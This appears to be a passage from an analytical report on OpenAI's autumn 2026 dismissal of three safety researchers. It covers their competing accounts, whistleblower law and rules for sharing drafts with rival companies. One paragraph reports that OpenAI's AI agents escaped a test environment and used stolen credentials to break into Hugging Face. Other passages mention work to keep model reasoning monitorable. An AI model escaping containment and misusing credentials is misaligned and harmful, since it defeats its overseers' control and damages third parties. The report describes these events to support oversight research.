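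Embedding may also make another study of several companies harder. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and a ban on working at two developers at once would force an evaluator to keep a separate team for each company. Someone would have to combine the teams' findings, and that person would know the secrets of every company in the study. The teams could instead pass on only what each company had agreed to publish, but then redactions would hide evidence from the people writing the joint conclusions as well as from the public.

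## Who may share unpublished material outside the company?

Researchers from different companies have to show each other drafts, early results and proposed definitions long before anyone reviews a finished paper. Otherwise they can't tell whether their experiments measure the same thing, or whether both companies could accept the argument. Sending every exchange through publication review would be too slow. If one company takes three weeks to review each exchange, ten exchanges would take it 30 weeks.

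Companies formally review work before publication, but much of a joint project depends on less formal permission, and a researcher may have to judge alone whether a draft is safe to send. Permission to collaborate lets a researcher work with certain outsiders on a subject, but it doesn't necessarily cover sharing a given document, such as last week's test results. Permission to publish is also separate, since a partner who is allowed to read the results may not be allowed to publish them.

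Even a careful person can find it difficult to judge what is safe to share, because a comment on someone else's draft can also reveal a secret. Suppose companies A and B want to limit how many steps of a calculation a model may do without writing anything readable. B proposes 200 steps. If A's researcher asks for 300, B can guess that A has, or plans, a model that uses between 200 and 300, even though the researcher sent no data and the draft contained nothing to delete.

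Trade secret law and competition law both give companies good reasons to control the sharing of unpublished material with outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked closely with people outside the company. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the three had broken its rules.

### The dismissals and the letter

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the week of 28 September 2026, and The Wall Street Journal first reported it on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had led the chain-of-thought paper before they joined OpenAI. Wang had worked on the 2020 report on trustworthy AI development as an OpenAI intern. She returned in 2025 and co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

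Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access to investigate, which critics thought was too little. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He had also studied why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which was a commercially sensitive question.

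On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted a short account of the dismissal on X. The table draws on the letter and on the posts reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
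|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and the reason was a pretext |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened the email by accident |

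### What the three wrote about their work

Balesni's case is the most relevant to joint research between rivals. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues describe him as "stewarding cross-company work on commitments to prevent loss of monitorability". He discussed this work with board members and top executives as he did it, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. He checked in with his managers throughout and "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them".

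This is a strong case that Balesni had permission to collaborate. The letter doesn't mention anyone else checking the edited materials or approving each one, so it is less clear who gave permission to share them. Balesni may not have needed further approval if OpenAI usually let researchers edit and send such materials on their own judgement. But if its policy required approval for each document, good faith and senior support for the project would not have been enough.

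The three don't name the other companies or explain how far the commitments had progressed. A commitment by rivals to avoid certain model designs could also raise questions under competition law, so OpenAI's lawyers would have had their own reasons to see the drafts.

In Korbak's defense, they argue that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies "in real time". They write that he tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time, and that close communication with the outside investigators was essential to building trust.

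Wang's explanation, which doesn't involve outsiders, is that the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, with nothing to distinguish them. She says she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message, and asked IT again to remove her access.

The three also deny leaking the story about Astra's design to The Information, and point out that the story undermined their own work on limits between companies. They had heard rumours that a board-level memo had been shared, but say that OpenAI never raised this with them and that the rumours are based on a mistake.

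They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. They also want OpenAI and its competitors to stop developments that further reduce monitorability while safety depends on it. Finally, they ask OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations".

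### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's position has been fairly consistent. In its first statement, in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, after the letter, it said they had violated "clear policies". AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed.

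OpenAI also denies that it punished a single misunderstanding. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This suggests that work was part of the problem, although OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini. If OpenAI is right, the table above leaves out much of what its investigators found.

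OpenAI denies that safety concerns or speaking out played any part in the dismissals. It said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. An unnamed research leader had already told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. In its public statement, OpenAI agreed that keeping advanced models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, itself included. This agreement is some evidence that the three did not lose their jobs for holding those views, but OpenAI may have shared their aims and still objected, with or without good reason, to how they pursued them.

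ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust". Employers can reasonably require trust, particularly from people who handle secrets that competitors would pay for, but other employees can't tell from a loss of trust which action to avoid.

### What remains private

OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three researchers allegedly shared, who received it or which rules they allegedly broke. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That description is too vague to match to any of the three researchers' accounts.

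The researchers haven't published the materials that Balesni shared, the messages between Korbak and METR, or any record of what their managers approved. They may not be free to, since these documents could contain confidential information. OpenAI also has reason to say little, because describing a leaked secret precisely may reveal more of it. Employers also rarely discuss an individual's misconduct in detail, partly for legal reasons. METR, which presumably knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

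OpenAI and the researchers disagree most sharply about the company's policies: OpenAI says it had "clear policies", while the researchers describe policies that were still changing. Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI might have had a clear general rule against giving outsiders confidential information, but no settled procedure for an investigation in which outsiders needed it. Staff would then have had to rely on custom, and ordinary work could have broken the general rule if it was read strictly.

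Evidence that colleagues had shared similar material without losing their jobs would support the claim that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext. OpenAI's case would be stronger if it showed that the three knew of a specific rule and broke it after a warning. Neither side has published such evidence.

### Why whistleblower law offers little help

In a post that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote that California generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, the police or someone inside their own company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The law is therefore less favourable to the researchers than U.S. Representative Greg Casar suggested when he said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand answers from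 the company. Bullock added that the lack of legal protection did not make the dismissals right, and he reserved judgement until more was known.

A rival company is a private third party too, so a researcher who sends it a draft would have no more protection. Whistleblower law is also a poor fit for the defence the three put forward. A whistleblower usually discloses something against the employer's wishes, but Korbak and Balesni say working with outsiders was part of their jobs. They would need proof of permission.

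### An earlier dispute over a shared document

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. What they had allegedly leaked was unclear at the time.

Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. Mowshowitz stressed in *OpenAI #8* that these details are only Aschenbrenner's version. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised at the company did not lead to his dismissal.

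Balesni's defence in 2026 was very similar. Both men say they removed sensitive details before sharing and acted within the company's customs. Their accounts suggest that OpenAI's staff and managers had not agreed on who decides whether a document is sensitive, though two accounts from dismissed employees can't establish what the customs were.

### Would written rules help?

Unclear rules most discourage people who share often, as joint research requires. Suppose a researcher believes that each exchange with an outsider carries a 2% chance of a serious accusation. One useful exchange might be worth that risk. Over 50 exchanges, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accusation is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The researcher may reasonably decide to work on something else.

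The three researchers ask for clear rules but don't draft any. A workable procedure would name the outside recipients, list what staff may send them without asking, and specify who decides about everything else. That person would need a deadline, because an approval that takes weeks is of little use in an urgent investigation. A short record of each decision would protect both the researchers and OpenAI. It would show what Korbak had permission to tell METR, so OpenAI could identify anything he had disclosed beyond that. It would also show who, if anyone, had checked Balesni's edited materials.

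Such a procedure would have done little to help Wang, whose case, by her account, concerns an inbox she should already have lost access to. It might not have changed the outcome for the other two either. If they repeatedly broke clear policies, as OpenAI says, they might have broken another. If OpenAI wanted a pretext, it could have looked for a different one, although a record of approvals would have made one harder to find.

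Clear rules can also be bad. A company might require a lawyer's approval for every message, which would end most informal collaboration and make it easier to dismiss people for small breaches. A rule about documents also doesn't cover what a researcher reveals by objecting to a proposal, as in the invented negotiation over 200 or 300 steps.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that OpenAI contradicted itself by promising evaluators information and then reportedly firing people for sharing it. This is less of a contradiction than it sounds, because a company can give evaluators access without letting every employee choose what to show them. But Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" less than three weeks before the dismissals, and staff could easily have taken this as encouragement to be open with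 them. With a written rule, staff would have known what the promise allowed them to share.

### What has changed since

OpenAI later published protocols, on 16 November, for the outside assessors working inside the company. They include sections on discussions with employees, disputes and publication. METR is one of these assessors, so the dismissals did not end OpenAI's work with it, although the three had feared they would.

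According to NPR, assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Approved employees can now be more confident that they are allowed to talk to Apollo, but an unapproved employee who notices a problem can't discuss it in depth with the assessors without OpenAI knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who criticised the programme, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and the people OpenAI did not think to approve may be the most useful for that.

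Transluce says that OpenAI must also approve each employee Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Rival companies could adapt this for joint papers by each naming a few researchers who may exchange drafts.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published general rules on what its employees may send to researchers at other companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published any in response to the dispute either. Each company may have internal rules, but a co-author at a rival company probably can't read them and has to trust that whoever sent a draft had permission.
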